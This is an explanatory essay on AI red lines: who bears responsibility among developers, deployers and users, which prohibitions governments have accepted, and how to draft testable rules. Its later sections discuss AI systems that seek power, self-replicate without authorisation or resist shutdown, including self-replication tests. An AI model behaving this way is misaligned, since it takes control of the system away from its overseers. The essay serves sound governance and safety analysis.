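# AI red lines and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users

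## What is an AI red line, and who are the developer, the deployer and the user?

An AI red line prohibits a use, behaviour or capability of artificial intelligence, whatever benefit crossing it might bring. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea to arms control, international humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines all rest on the premise that some risks call for prohibition rather than management. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* applies the same premise to AI. This civil-society campaign, launched in September 2025 and run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit AI uses and behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

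Prohibiting something does not settle who must prevent it, or who is held responsible if it happens anyway. These questions are hard to answer for AI because several parties usually contribute to what a system does. Suppose that company A trains an image model, and company B uses it to build a public app. C, a customer of B, uploads a photograph of a colleague, D, and has the app turn it into a sexual image without D's consent. C has clearly wronged D, but it is less clear whether A did wrong by training a model that could make such an image, or B by running an app that made it on request.

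### Red lines and risk limits

Most safety regulation weighs risks against benefits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. The bottom band contains risks so small that HSE does not usually require further action to reduce them; its guideline is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The middle band contains risks that people tolerate for benefits such as jobs or cheap electricity, provided that whoever creates the risks keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. The top band contains risks that HSE regards as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits". For the risk of death, the top band starts at about 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

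A red line resembles the top band but is stricter. HSE's boundary is a level of risk, so an operator who lowers the risk enough may continue the activity, and HSE may also allow an activity that fails the test to continue for "exceptional reasons". A red line of the campaign's kind prohibits the act itself, whatever the level of risk, and allows no exceptions. A ban on letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons still applies even if an engineer shows that the system rarely errs.

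Some commitments described as red lines are less strict. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". This is a risk limit, because a company with good enough safeguards may go ahead.

Refusing to weigh costs against benefits has drawbacks. HSE concedes that fixed limits can push regulators towards unrealistic worst-case scenarios, and so towards safety at disproportionate cost. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers raised similar worries about red lines for AI systems that do AI research on their own. One feared that lines drawn too early would hamper beneficial work. Another thought that the more concrete a line becomes, the further it drifts from the abstract danger that motivated it. A former researcher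 at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

The people who draft a red line still weigh its costs and benefits, but they do so once, not each time a company or a ministry has a good reason for an exception. This approach seems most suitable when the harm is irreversible, and least suitable when the forbidden thing has many good uses.

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

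A use line forbids people or organisations from doing something with an AI system, even if the system can do it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries), gives the example of mass surveillance in public spaces. Under a use line, the first duty falls on the people who put the system to work. In the case of A, B, C and D, a ban on making sexual images of real people without their consent would bind C first.

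A behaviour line forbids the system itself to do something, even on instruction. The same essay gives the example of a system that refuses every request for help with biological weapons, including requests that users craft to get round its safeguards ("jailbreaks"). Software cannot be fined, so the duty falls on whoever builds the system, who must design it to refuse and demonstrate before release that it does. For the image app, that means B, together with A, which built the model inside it.

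A capability line is defined by what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. Companies write these lines as capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which set safeguards or a halt are required. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, under which OpenAI is to "halt further development" if a model passes a critical level of skill in cyber-attack, until it has specified adequate safeguards. This duty falls on the developer that trains the model, and it applies before there are any customers. The equivalent for A would be a rule against releasing any model that can produce a sexual image of a recognisable person.

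The difference between behaviour and capability matters in practice, though people often treat them as the same and the campaign itself lists both under "AI behaviors". If A trains its model to refuse sexual requests, the model complies with a behaviour line as long as it keeps refusing. But it breaches a capability line even while it refuses, because it still has the ability, which anyone who gets past the refusals can use.

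The choice of target also determines how a rule can be enforced. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper on rules outside the United States and China, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note that testers can measure a capability before release, whereas a banned use shows up only in what people do. They add outcomes as a further target, for rules that forbid a specified harmful result regardless of design or intent and that authorities enforce through incident reports and liability. They dropped the simple split between uses and behaviours because legislatures nearly always regulate people's conduct, so almost every prohibition would have fallen into one category. Of the 127 prohibitions in their sample, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The sample includes guidance and unpassed bills, so these figures describe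 how officials draft rules more than how they enforce them.

There is a serious case that the legislatures are right to concentrate on use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that one general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants. A rule about the model itself can only target technical properties, like its size or the computing power used to train it, and those are poor proxies for any particular harm. Jackson and colleagues likewise treat capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, since harm also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and how well the target defends itself.

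Schwab and colleagues note that whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, while the images may appear wherever the model is used. Prevention is most effective before a user types the request. How responsibility should be divided therefore depends largely on how many legitimate uses rely on the same dangerous ability, and on whether anyone after the developer can still stop the harm.

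### The supply chain

The supply chain is the sequence of parties from the developer of a model to its user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party knows. The developer understands the model's limitations and the ways it is known to fail, but not how others will use it. The firm that adapts the model for the settings where harm occurs is often smaller and less technically capable. Users know best what they want the system for, but may know nothing about its faults. The recipient, D, is at the far end and experiences the result without having had any part in producing it.

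Reed and colleagues argue that, because no party sees the whole chain, giving one party every obligation would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. This argument does not help C, who knew exactly what the image was. It partly helps A and B, who had not heard of C or D but may well have known that some customers would try this.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own names for these parties, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then markets it or brings the system into use under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in the course of a "personal non-professional activity".

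In the example, A is a provider if it markets its model under its own name. B is also a provider, of the app, and appears to fit the Act's narrower term "downstream provider", which means one that builds an AI model into its own system. B is a deployer only when it uses the app itself, for example to make advertising pictures. Usage outside the Act is looser. Reed and colleagues would call B the deployer and keep "user" for what the Act calls a deployer. C makes the image at home for private reasons, so C is not a deployer and therefore not an "operator", the Act's collective term for regulated parties. C's act may still be a crime or a civil wrong under other law.

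The limits of the private-use exclusion are uncertain, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of these definitions, treats them as a matter for interpretation. For example, if C makes the image during office hours on the employer's account, the motive is private but the tool is professional, and the wording does not clearly settle which of them counts.

None of the 68 definitions in the Act's original text describes D. *Recital 13* of the preamble, as published by the European Commission, acknowledges only that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does bear on D's position, though. It covers use that departs from the provider's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". If B sells a photo editor whose terms forbid sexual images, C's request is misuse, but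 B can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

The law can act on this chain before or after harm occurs. Before harm, it can ban a practice, require a licence, or make a product pass a test. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, provides for the certification of self-driving vehicles and includes what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test. After harm, the law can impose liability, which makes someone compensate the victim, or penalties such as fines and imprisonment, which punish the wrongdoer whether or not the victim receives anything. A ban on a use is in place before harm, but the authorities can usually enforce it only after somebody has broken it.

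Advocates of red lines tend to favour the earlier moment. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, fines and criminal penalties may address some harms but cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control, so developers should have to prove safety first, as the operators of nuclear plants do. This argument is persuasive for catastrophes but weaker in D's case, because the courts still function afterwards and can punish C and award damages. Still, these remedies come too late to spare D, and they depend on D finding out about the image and on somebody being able to pay.

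Liability takes several forms, including negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a party is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, D would have to show that B could have foreseen requests like C's, that a careful company would have blocked them, and that the missing safeguard led to the image. Under strict liability, a party is liable even if it was careful, so someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, however good the cage was. The victim has to prove only the harm and its cause. Lawyers disagree about whether strict liability should apply to any AI systems.

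Product liability holds the makers and sellers of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes. Lawyers usually call it strict because the victim need not prove carelessness, but the victim must still prove the defect. In disputes over a product's design, the main question is often whether a safer design was reasonable, which brings the test close to negligence. D and B would argue over whether an image app without a working filter is defective or is a sound tool that C abused.

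Vicarious liability makes one party liable for the wrongs of another who acts on its behalf, typically an employer for an employee. If one of B's engineers carelessly disabled the filter in the course of the job, B would be liable even if its managers had done nothing wrong. C is B's customer and does not act for B, so B would not be vicariously liable for C's wrongs.

When several parties are liable, the law also has to divide the loss among them, which is called apportionment. Suppose a court puts D's loss at €100,000 and finds C 70 per cent at fault, B 20 per cent and A 10 per cent. If each party owes only its own share and C has no money, D collects only €30,000. Under joint and several liability, D may claim the whole €100,000 from B, who must then try to recover €70,000 from C and €10,000 from A. Since C can't pay, B recovers only A's €10,000 and bears €90,000 of the loss despite being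 only 20 per cent at fault. B will object that this is unfair, and D, who was not at fault at all, will answer that someone has to bear the shortfall.

### Why a prohibition needs someone to answer for it

Schwab and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the prohibitions in their sample do not mention who would notice a breach. Of the remainder, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 per cent name an outside monitor. Absolute bans, the closest thing in the sample to red lines, omit detection more often, with 27 of 39 naming no means of it. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to such bans usually appearing in criminal statutes and ethics charters. Ethics charters have little beyond reputation to enforce them, but a criminal ban has police and prosecutors behind it even if the text names no monitor, so the 56 per cent figure overstates the share of prohibitions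 that nobody would enforce.

The gap can exist even with a criminal ban. If the law forbids the image but binds only C, and C used an anonymous account, nobody is held responsible for breaking it. B might be able to identify C from its records, and could block the next such request, but would have no legal reason to do either. Liability without a prohibition fails in a different way, because a company that can afford the damages may keep paying them and let the harm continue. A red line exists to rule out that trade between harm and benefit.

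## Which red lines have been proposed, and which have governments accepted?

Scientists and campaigners have proposed red lines for AI since at least 2018. Governments have accepted several of them, but usually in non-binding recommendations and summit statements, so even a line that many governments accept may have no legal force.

### Proposals from 2018 to 2025

Hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society organisations supported the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the guidelines include a "Termination Principle", under which an AI system must be shut down once people can no longer ensure meaningful control over it. The campaign's own list of possible red lines includes a stricter version that prohibits developing any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it. This version would apply before any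 loss of control, because developers would have to show in advance that the off switch works.

In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. They called for a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, which means rating people on their general conduct or character. This red line on use is aimed mainly at governments, since few others can watch a whole population. No other AI red line has the formal support of so many states, but the recommendation is not binding.

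The third proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Its 2024 Beijing statement called for several red lines, including one restricting systems that can replicate or evolve without human oversight. The campaign's version prohibits developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones, so they would need to know how much help counts as significant, and whether a manager's general approval counts as authorisation.

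Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting on 22 September 2025. The campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. The campaign now claims over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Some senior company staff signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. No government signed, and most of the politicians on the list are former office-holders or sitting legislators.

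The campaign offers ten examples of red lines, from nuclear command to AI systems that pass themselves off as human, but it endorses none of them and leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". This probably helped it collect signatures, because people who disagree about the wording of a ban on autonomous weapons can still agree that some bans are needed. However, it also means that the Call contains no defined red line that a government could accept.

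It is also unclear what governments are meant to achieve by the deadline. The Call urges them to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 that is already "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". In its answers to frequently asked questions, however, the campaign describes two more modest outcomes for the same date. These are a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, and a joint statement by ministers of willing states that opens negotiations on a treaty. Fifteen months was a reasonable time for agreeing to negotiate, but a short time for reaching an enforceable agreement.

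### Six domains or seven

In the six months after its launch, the campaign held six workshops in five countries, with representatives from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and elsewhere. The organisers report that the same six risk areas "surfaced independently" at every workshop. "Independently" seems too strong, since one campaign convened them all. One was a London meeting of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, with 76 experts from 16 countries. But Schwab and colleagues report that participants in the seventh Athens Roundtable judged red lines necessary in seven domains, and that list does not match the campaign's six areas.

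| Athens Roundtable | Global Call workshops |
|---|---|
| Large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | Mass manipulation; children's safety (two separate domains) |
| Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats | CBRN uplift |
| Cyber-offensive capabilities | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | No separate domain; treated as part of offensive cyber |
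| Lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| Human rights and justice | None |

"Uplift" here means a significant increase in someone's ability to develop or use such weapons. "Loss of control" covers systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, including those that resist oversight.

A ban on cyber-attacks would stop an AI system from breaking into a power grid, but it would not stop the grid's operator from handing the controls to an AI system and leaving no human able to intervene. The Athens domain would cover that case.

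The larger gap is human rights and justice, the domain that includes mass surveillance. The campaign names a red line on surveillance among its ten examples and cites the UNESCO Recommendation in support. Surveillance is missing only from the list of domains on which the workshops converged. Part of the reason is that, as the organisers describe it, the list covers only subjects that came up at every workshop, so it would omit any raised at only some of them.

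It is harder to establish why surveillance did not come up everywhere, but the most likely reason is that governments do it themselves. The campaign describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and argues that even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. Surveillance of a country's own residents usually stays inside the border, and the government that would have to accept the ban may find it useful. There is some evidence for this on the campaign's site, which reports that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that ruled out using its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the company refused early in 2026 to drop those limits. A department that asks a company to drop such limits is unlikely to welcome a treaty that makes them permanent.

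This would also explain why a ban that 193 states had adopted was missing from a list of points of convergence. Governments found it easy to condemn mass surveillance in a non-binding document, but the workshops were discussing red lines that might bind them.

### What twenty jurisdictions have prohibited

Schwab and colleagues asked whether existing national rules could be the basis for an international agreement. They studied twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models but still influence how people use them. The sample includes Kenya, Peru and France, and counts the EU as a separate jurisdiction.

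Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms everywhere. They accepted only original legal and policy texts and used an eight-step test to decide whether each one dealt with general-purpose AI, which 101 documents passed. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The team recorded that a jurisdiction had no rule on a subject only after completing the full search, so its findings that no rule exists are more informative than those of most policy trackers.

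The 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found match the international debate poorly. The seven Athens domains cover 54 per cent of them, and the six workshop domains only 43 per cent. The difference comes mainly from human rights and justice, which accounts for fifteen prohibitions, twelve of them on surveillance. Nine of those twelve fit none of the six workshop domains, and eight of the nine come from the EU's AI Act. They concern practices such as scraping facial images and inferring people's political opinions from biometric data. Schwab and colleagues call these provisions the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample.

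The study found very few provisions on catastrophic risks. One prohibits CBRN uplift, and none prohibits offensive cyber capability or autonomous control of infrastructure. More than half of the provisions in the most severe domains concern loss of control, and nearly three quarters of those are in documents from the United Arab Emirates.

Governments that address the same risk also describe it differently. On loss of control, Emirati ethics documents say that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales's assessment framework for government agencies limits self-replication and calls for real-time kill switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes an obligation on the developer not to proceed. Negotiators could not merge these rules by editing, because a system might satisfy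 one and breach another. For example, an agent that asks for approval before each critical action complies with the Indian rule even if it has no kill switch.

These counts probably understate what national law covers. The study excluded defence and national security, where many rules are unpublished, so it cannot measure what governments have decided about autonomous weapons. It also excluded technology-neutral laws that do not mention AI. In most countries, it is a crime under chemical weapons laws to make a nerve agent with a chatbot's help, and under hacking laws to use an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers. In the previous section's terms, these ordinary criminal laws bind C but not A. The study does show that hardly any of these jurisdictions has prohibited developers from building or releasing a model that gives such help.

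### What governments have accepted

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only legally binding international treaty on AI. It commits its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Schwab and colleagues note that its text does not mention loss of control or CBRN uplift. Governments have accepted only non-binding statements on the gravest risks.

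The clearest red line concerns nuclear weapons. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The campaign cites this as proof that rivals can agree on a red line, but in one place it describes the agreement as covering decisions over the use of nuclear weapons, and in another as covering launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions". The second description is much broader, since command and control includes the systems that detect an attack and pass on orders. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles, a human still decides whether to fire, but based on false information. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was worried about this wider problem when he told the Security Council in November 2026 that integrating AI with nuclear command, control and communication systems was "a recipe for catastrophe"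 (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Agreement on other military uses has been patchier. In February 2026, 35 of 85 states signed a declaration on military AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans. He counted it among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

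Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent telling the broadcaster CNBC that the two men had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first rule covers every military decision but requires only that a human be involved, which an officer might satisfy by approving a list of targets in a few seconds. The second rules out autonomy, but only for major actions, and Bessent did not say what makes an action major. A drone that picks out and kills one soldier on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

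The Chinese account is more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that a Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI and that the summit ended without a major breakthrough. Neither government has explained how the understanding on military decisions would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* nine days after the meeting. For now, the reported understanding is best read as one official's description of a conversation. It is still useful because the Chinese and American positions it reports are compatible, and diplomats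 could turn them into a written text.

A wider agreement faces a more basic obstacle, which is that Xi urges safeguards on AI while Trump resists curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported this disagreement on the day the presidents met, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) had reported much the same division at the White House in September. The two governments with the leading developers seem able to agree on limits to what their armies do with AI, but they have not agreed on limits to what their companies build.

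### The United Nations and the deadline

The campaign hoped that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum open to every country, would define clear and verifiable red lines at its July 2026 meeting in Geneva and record them in an outcome document. Later speeches by UN officials suggest that this did not happen.

On 7 September the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, opened a session of the Human Rights Council with a speech recorded in *HRC63* (2026). He welcomed the creation of the Dialogue and of a UN scientific panel on AI, but asked where the action was. He proposed that, at a minimum, countries hosting AI and countries in its supply chains come together around "agreed red lines", with independent verification, and he promised to write to AI companies himself. Including the supply chains means more states would have to agree, presumably among them the countries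 that make the chips, whose cooperation a treaty might need as much as that of the countries where the models are trained. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines' as nations compete* (2026) reported that governments were bringing competing proposals to the same session.

On 24 November, five weeks before the deadline, Guterres was still telling the Security Council that cooperation "means agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI systems", along with common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also repeated his call for states to start negotiating a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. He would hardly have spoken this way if governments had already agreed on red lines or even opened talks on them, so the agreement that the Call demanded did not exist in late November. Nothing in his speech suggested that one would come before the end of the year. A General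 Assembly resolution inviting negotiations would have met the campaign's more modest version of the target.

The campaign describes the year more favourably. It cites diplomats from over twenty countries who have engaged with it and political leaders who have voiced support for binding guardrails. The list of leaders needs some caution because it includes Pope Francis, who died five months before the Call began.

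The campaign also recommends that a coalition of willing states write a treaty without the largest powers, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. But the states most likely to join are middle powers, which by Schwab and colleagues' definition host no developer of the most advanced models. Their treaty could govern what companies sell and what people do within their borders, but it could not directly stop anyone from training a dangerous model in California or Beijing.

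### Extreme risks or abuses already happening

An international agreement could concentrate on catastrophes or start with the abuses that AI already makes easier. The campaign gives priority to severe and potentially irreversible harm, which courts cannot put right afterwards. Such harm is also the most likely to cross borders, so no country can protect itself through domestic law alone. The survey of twenty jurisdictions found that national rules on AI were thinnest in these areas.

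States also already have legal duties concerning the abuses. A June 2026 report on those duties from Türk's office, summarised in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026), sets out how international human rights law applies to AI systems throughout their life. Someone who wants the Call to stay narrow can argue that mass surveillance only requires enforcing existing law, while loss of control requires new law.

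However, those existing duties have not stopped the abuses. In his September speech, Türk named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia among the countries where digital surveillance is becoming a more powerful tool of repression. Rules against rights abuses are also easier to write, because drafters can see what they are trying to forbid, whereas nobody has yet seen the kind of loss of control that the most serious warnings describe. The EU's eight provisions on surveillance are already in force and could serve as a model. A list that omits surveillance also raises a question of fairness, because governments would be agreeing to restrain companies, terrorists and each other, but not their own surveillance of their residents.

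The list of six also doesn't separate future catastrophes from present harms. It includes AI-generated sexual images of children, which people already make, and autonomous weapons, which may already be killing people. Türk cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August. Inclusion seems to depend on how readily governments will condemn a practice in front of one another, which is a reasonable way to choose where to begin negotiating but a poor way to decide which harms are unacceptable.

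Leaving a line on surveillance for a separate treaty is defensible if including it would drive away the agreement's most important signatories, because a ban on AI help with biological weapons also protects people under repressive governments. Otherwise, the omission achieves nothing. No negotiation has yet tested whether those signatories would leave. Türk asked for red lines against AI that escapes human control and, in the same passage, for attention to what AI does to work, democracy and the environment.

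D's case also falls outside the narrower list. The workshop's children's safety domain would only cover the image C made if D were a child. For an adult, none of the six domains clearly applies, and D would have to rely on domestic law.

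## How can a red line be written so that a system can be tested against it?

Most proposed red lines are one sentence long. That is enough to convey what the drafters fear, but a tester who must pass or fail a system needs to know exactly what counts as crossing the line and what evidence would show whether the system has crossed it. Jackson and colleagues found that existing definitions of intolerable risk are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. The Global Call's research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, lists formalisation and legal drafting among the projects that still need people.

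### The parts of a testable prohibition

A prohibition that a tester can apply has seven parts. The table fills them in for company B's image app, on the assumption that lawmakers want to stop it from producing images like the one C made of D.

| Part | What it settles | A rule for B's app |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Who must comply | Any company that offers an image generator to the public |
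| Forbidden act or ability | What must not happen, or must not be possible | Producing a sexual image of a recognisable real person |
| Threshold | How much, or how often, counts as a breach | One image |
| State of mind | Whether anyone must have known or intended it | Nobody need have intended it |
| Exceptions | When the act is allowed | The person shown has consented, and the company has checked |
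| Evidence | What demonstrates compliance | Results of test requests, including attempts to get round the filter |
| Burden of proof | Who must supply the evidence | The company, before release |

A red line applies whatever the benefits of crossing it, so any exception needs care. Consent is an acceptable exception because it changes the act itself. An image D had agreed to would not wrong D. An exception for images of "sufficient artistic value" would let B argue the merits of each case, which would turn the red line into a risk limit.

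A red line on a system's behaviour should apply whatever the system's reasons, because testers can observe what a system does but have no reliable way to establish what it was trying to do. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (The Future Society, 2026) reports that participants in the Athens Roundtable session on red lines called this a fundamental scientific gap. A ban on "deliberate" self-copying, for example, would be almost untestable. State of mind matters most in rules that bind people, where a court may well ask whether one person knew that another had not consented.

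A threshold is hard to set when the prohibited behaviour or ability comes in degrees. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, proposes that a good tripwire should be tied to a threat model, a plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm, and not chosen only because it is easy to measure. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) says a red line should be clear, prohibit something obviously unacceptable and apply universally, but acknowledges that some of its own examples fall short. A ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. For example, a chemist may be able to use a remark that means nothing to a novice.

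Testing a system against a red line requires evidence that an inspector can collect. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors should be able to verify a rule on large-scale AI if its drafters can state it as measurable properties of models, data and code. A red line that relies on the term "recognisable real person" does not yet meet that condition.

### Two boundaries and a grey area

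*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* sets out a method for dealing with such words. Drafters fix one boundary where the behaviour is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. For "recognisable", an invented face is definitely acceptable and an altered photograph of D is definitely unacceptable. The grey area includes a cartoon of D, a face that resembles D's by chance, and a headless body with D's distinctive tattoo. Policymakers, regulators and experts decide these cases, and developers then have to prove that their systems comply.

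*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) objects that red lines written case by case are always reactive, because the number of dangerous outputs and phrasings is unbounded and regulators add each new line only after something has gone wrong. Instead, it proposes defining danger by the patterns of reasoning that produce bad outputs. The objection is strong against a list of banned requests but weaker against the two-boundary method, in which the cases clarify a general rule that also covers cases nobody has considered. Red lines about reasoning would also need a reliable measure of how a model reasons, which is harder to obtain than a record of what it did.

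The method works well only if the cases share something that a tester can observe. Power-seeking is the standard example of a behaviour whose cases do not. The 2024 Beijing statement, as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), says that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The OECD site's essay raises the question of whether this would cover a persuasive answer, or an agent that obtains more computing power to finish a harmless task. It suggests a more specific test, which is whether an action gives the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future".

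That definition is too broad. An agent that installs software, or asks its user for a database password, can achieve more afterwards than before. Adding "unduly" excludes these cases, but the tester then has to judge what is undue. The essay also suggests a list of special cases, such as an agent giving itself administrator rights or spending money that nobody allotted to it. Each item can be tested, but an agent that gained influence in some unlisted way, perhaps by making itself indispensable to an official, would pass the test.

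Participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed a blunter alternative, denying advanced models access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial or cloud computing services. An inspector could check compliance, but the rule would also prohibit useful agents that manage cloud servers. The participants worried that a capable system could get around the rule by persuading people to act on its behalf.

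### Drafting a line on self-replication

Copying is easier to define because it leaves traces such as new processes, transferred files and fresh login credentials, but the published wordings differ. The Beijing statement says no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which is a capability line. The World Economic Forum's version is a behaviour line, saying that systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". Read literally, the Beijing wording also forbids a system from copying itself with permission but without human help.

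A simple first draft of a red line might be: *An AI system must not copy itself without explicit human authorisation.* Testing this wording against hard cases quickly reveals its weaknesses.

Suppose that an agent looks after a developer's servers and backs them up to a second site every night, including its own weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). An engineer set this up in March. The draft allows the backups if that one instruction covers every night since, but it does not say whether it does. Exempting stored files altogether, on the grounds that a file does nothing until someone runs it, would also allow an agent to send its weights to a stranger's computer, where somebody else could run them.

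Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise 200 contracts, and the agent starts twenty copies of itself to read ten each. The user authorised the summary but never mentioned copies. A strict reading of the draft forbids this sensible way of dividing the work. A loose reading, under which approving a task approves whatever it needs, permits any number of copies for any purpose.

If an agent opens twenty new sessions with a model on the developer's servers, no weights move, and it is unclear whether the sessions are copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision, so the sessions would not count. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) requires only that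 the system create, without help, a separate running copy with the same functionality, so they probably would.

A third difficulty is that self-replication tests measure an ability, and whether using it breaks the line depends on what the operator authorised. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), testers gave an agent a service to keep running under heavy load and measured how often it recognised the overload, deployed a replica of itself and restored stability without help. An operator who wants a reliable service might welcome that result. The 2026 version adds a harsher setting, in which an automated process periodically shuts services down to reclaim resources. An agent that restores them could be repairing a fault or resisting a shutdown, and its actions would look the same.

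Finally, C might tell an agent to install itself on an employer's server without the employer's knowledge. The draft allows this because a human has explicitly authorised the copy.

Most of these problems concern the word "authorisation". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal framework for AI agents, starts from the point that agents replicate too fast for anyone to decide each time. It would have people settle the terms beforehand by registering each copy, limiting its permissions, setting an expiry date and naming a responsible person. An agent could not approve a request that its own copy had raised. A second draft can borrow these ideas:

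> A developer or deployer must not release or run an AI system that starts a copy of itself, or sends its weights to another machine, without written authorisation. A person with authority over both the system and the receiving machines must sign the authorisation in advance. It must name the machines, cap the total number of copies, including copies of copies, limit what the copies may access, and set a time at which they stop. A copy is any running instance that can do substantially the same work, wherever its weights are. No system may approve its own copying, or restart a copy that an authorised person or process has stopped. Even one copy outside the authorisation is a breach, whatever its purpose. The developer must demonstrate compliance before release, and the deployer must log every copy.

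The nightly backup passes if the authorisation names the second site and is still in force. The contract-reading agent passes if its deployer has allowed twenty copies, but a twenty-first would be a breach. Without the cap on copies of copies, each copy could start twenty more, and the third generation alone would number 8,000. C's instruction fails because C has no authority over the employer's server. The agent that restores its services may replace a copy that crashed but not one that the resource manager removed.

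The phrase "substantially the same work" in the redraft is still ambiguous. An exact duplicate is clearly a copy and a small program that sorts email clearly is not, but a smaller model trained on the agent's outputs could be either. Drafters could settle this by measurement, for example by counting as a copy any system that passes a fixed share of the tests the original passes.

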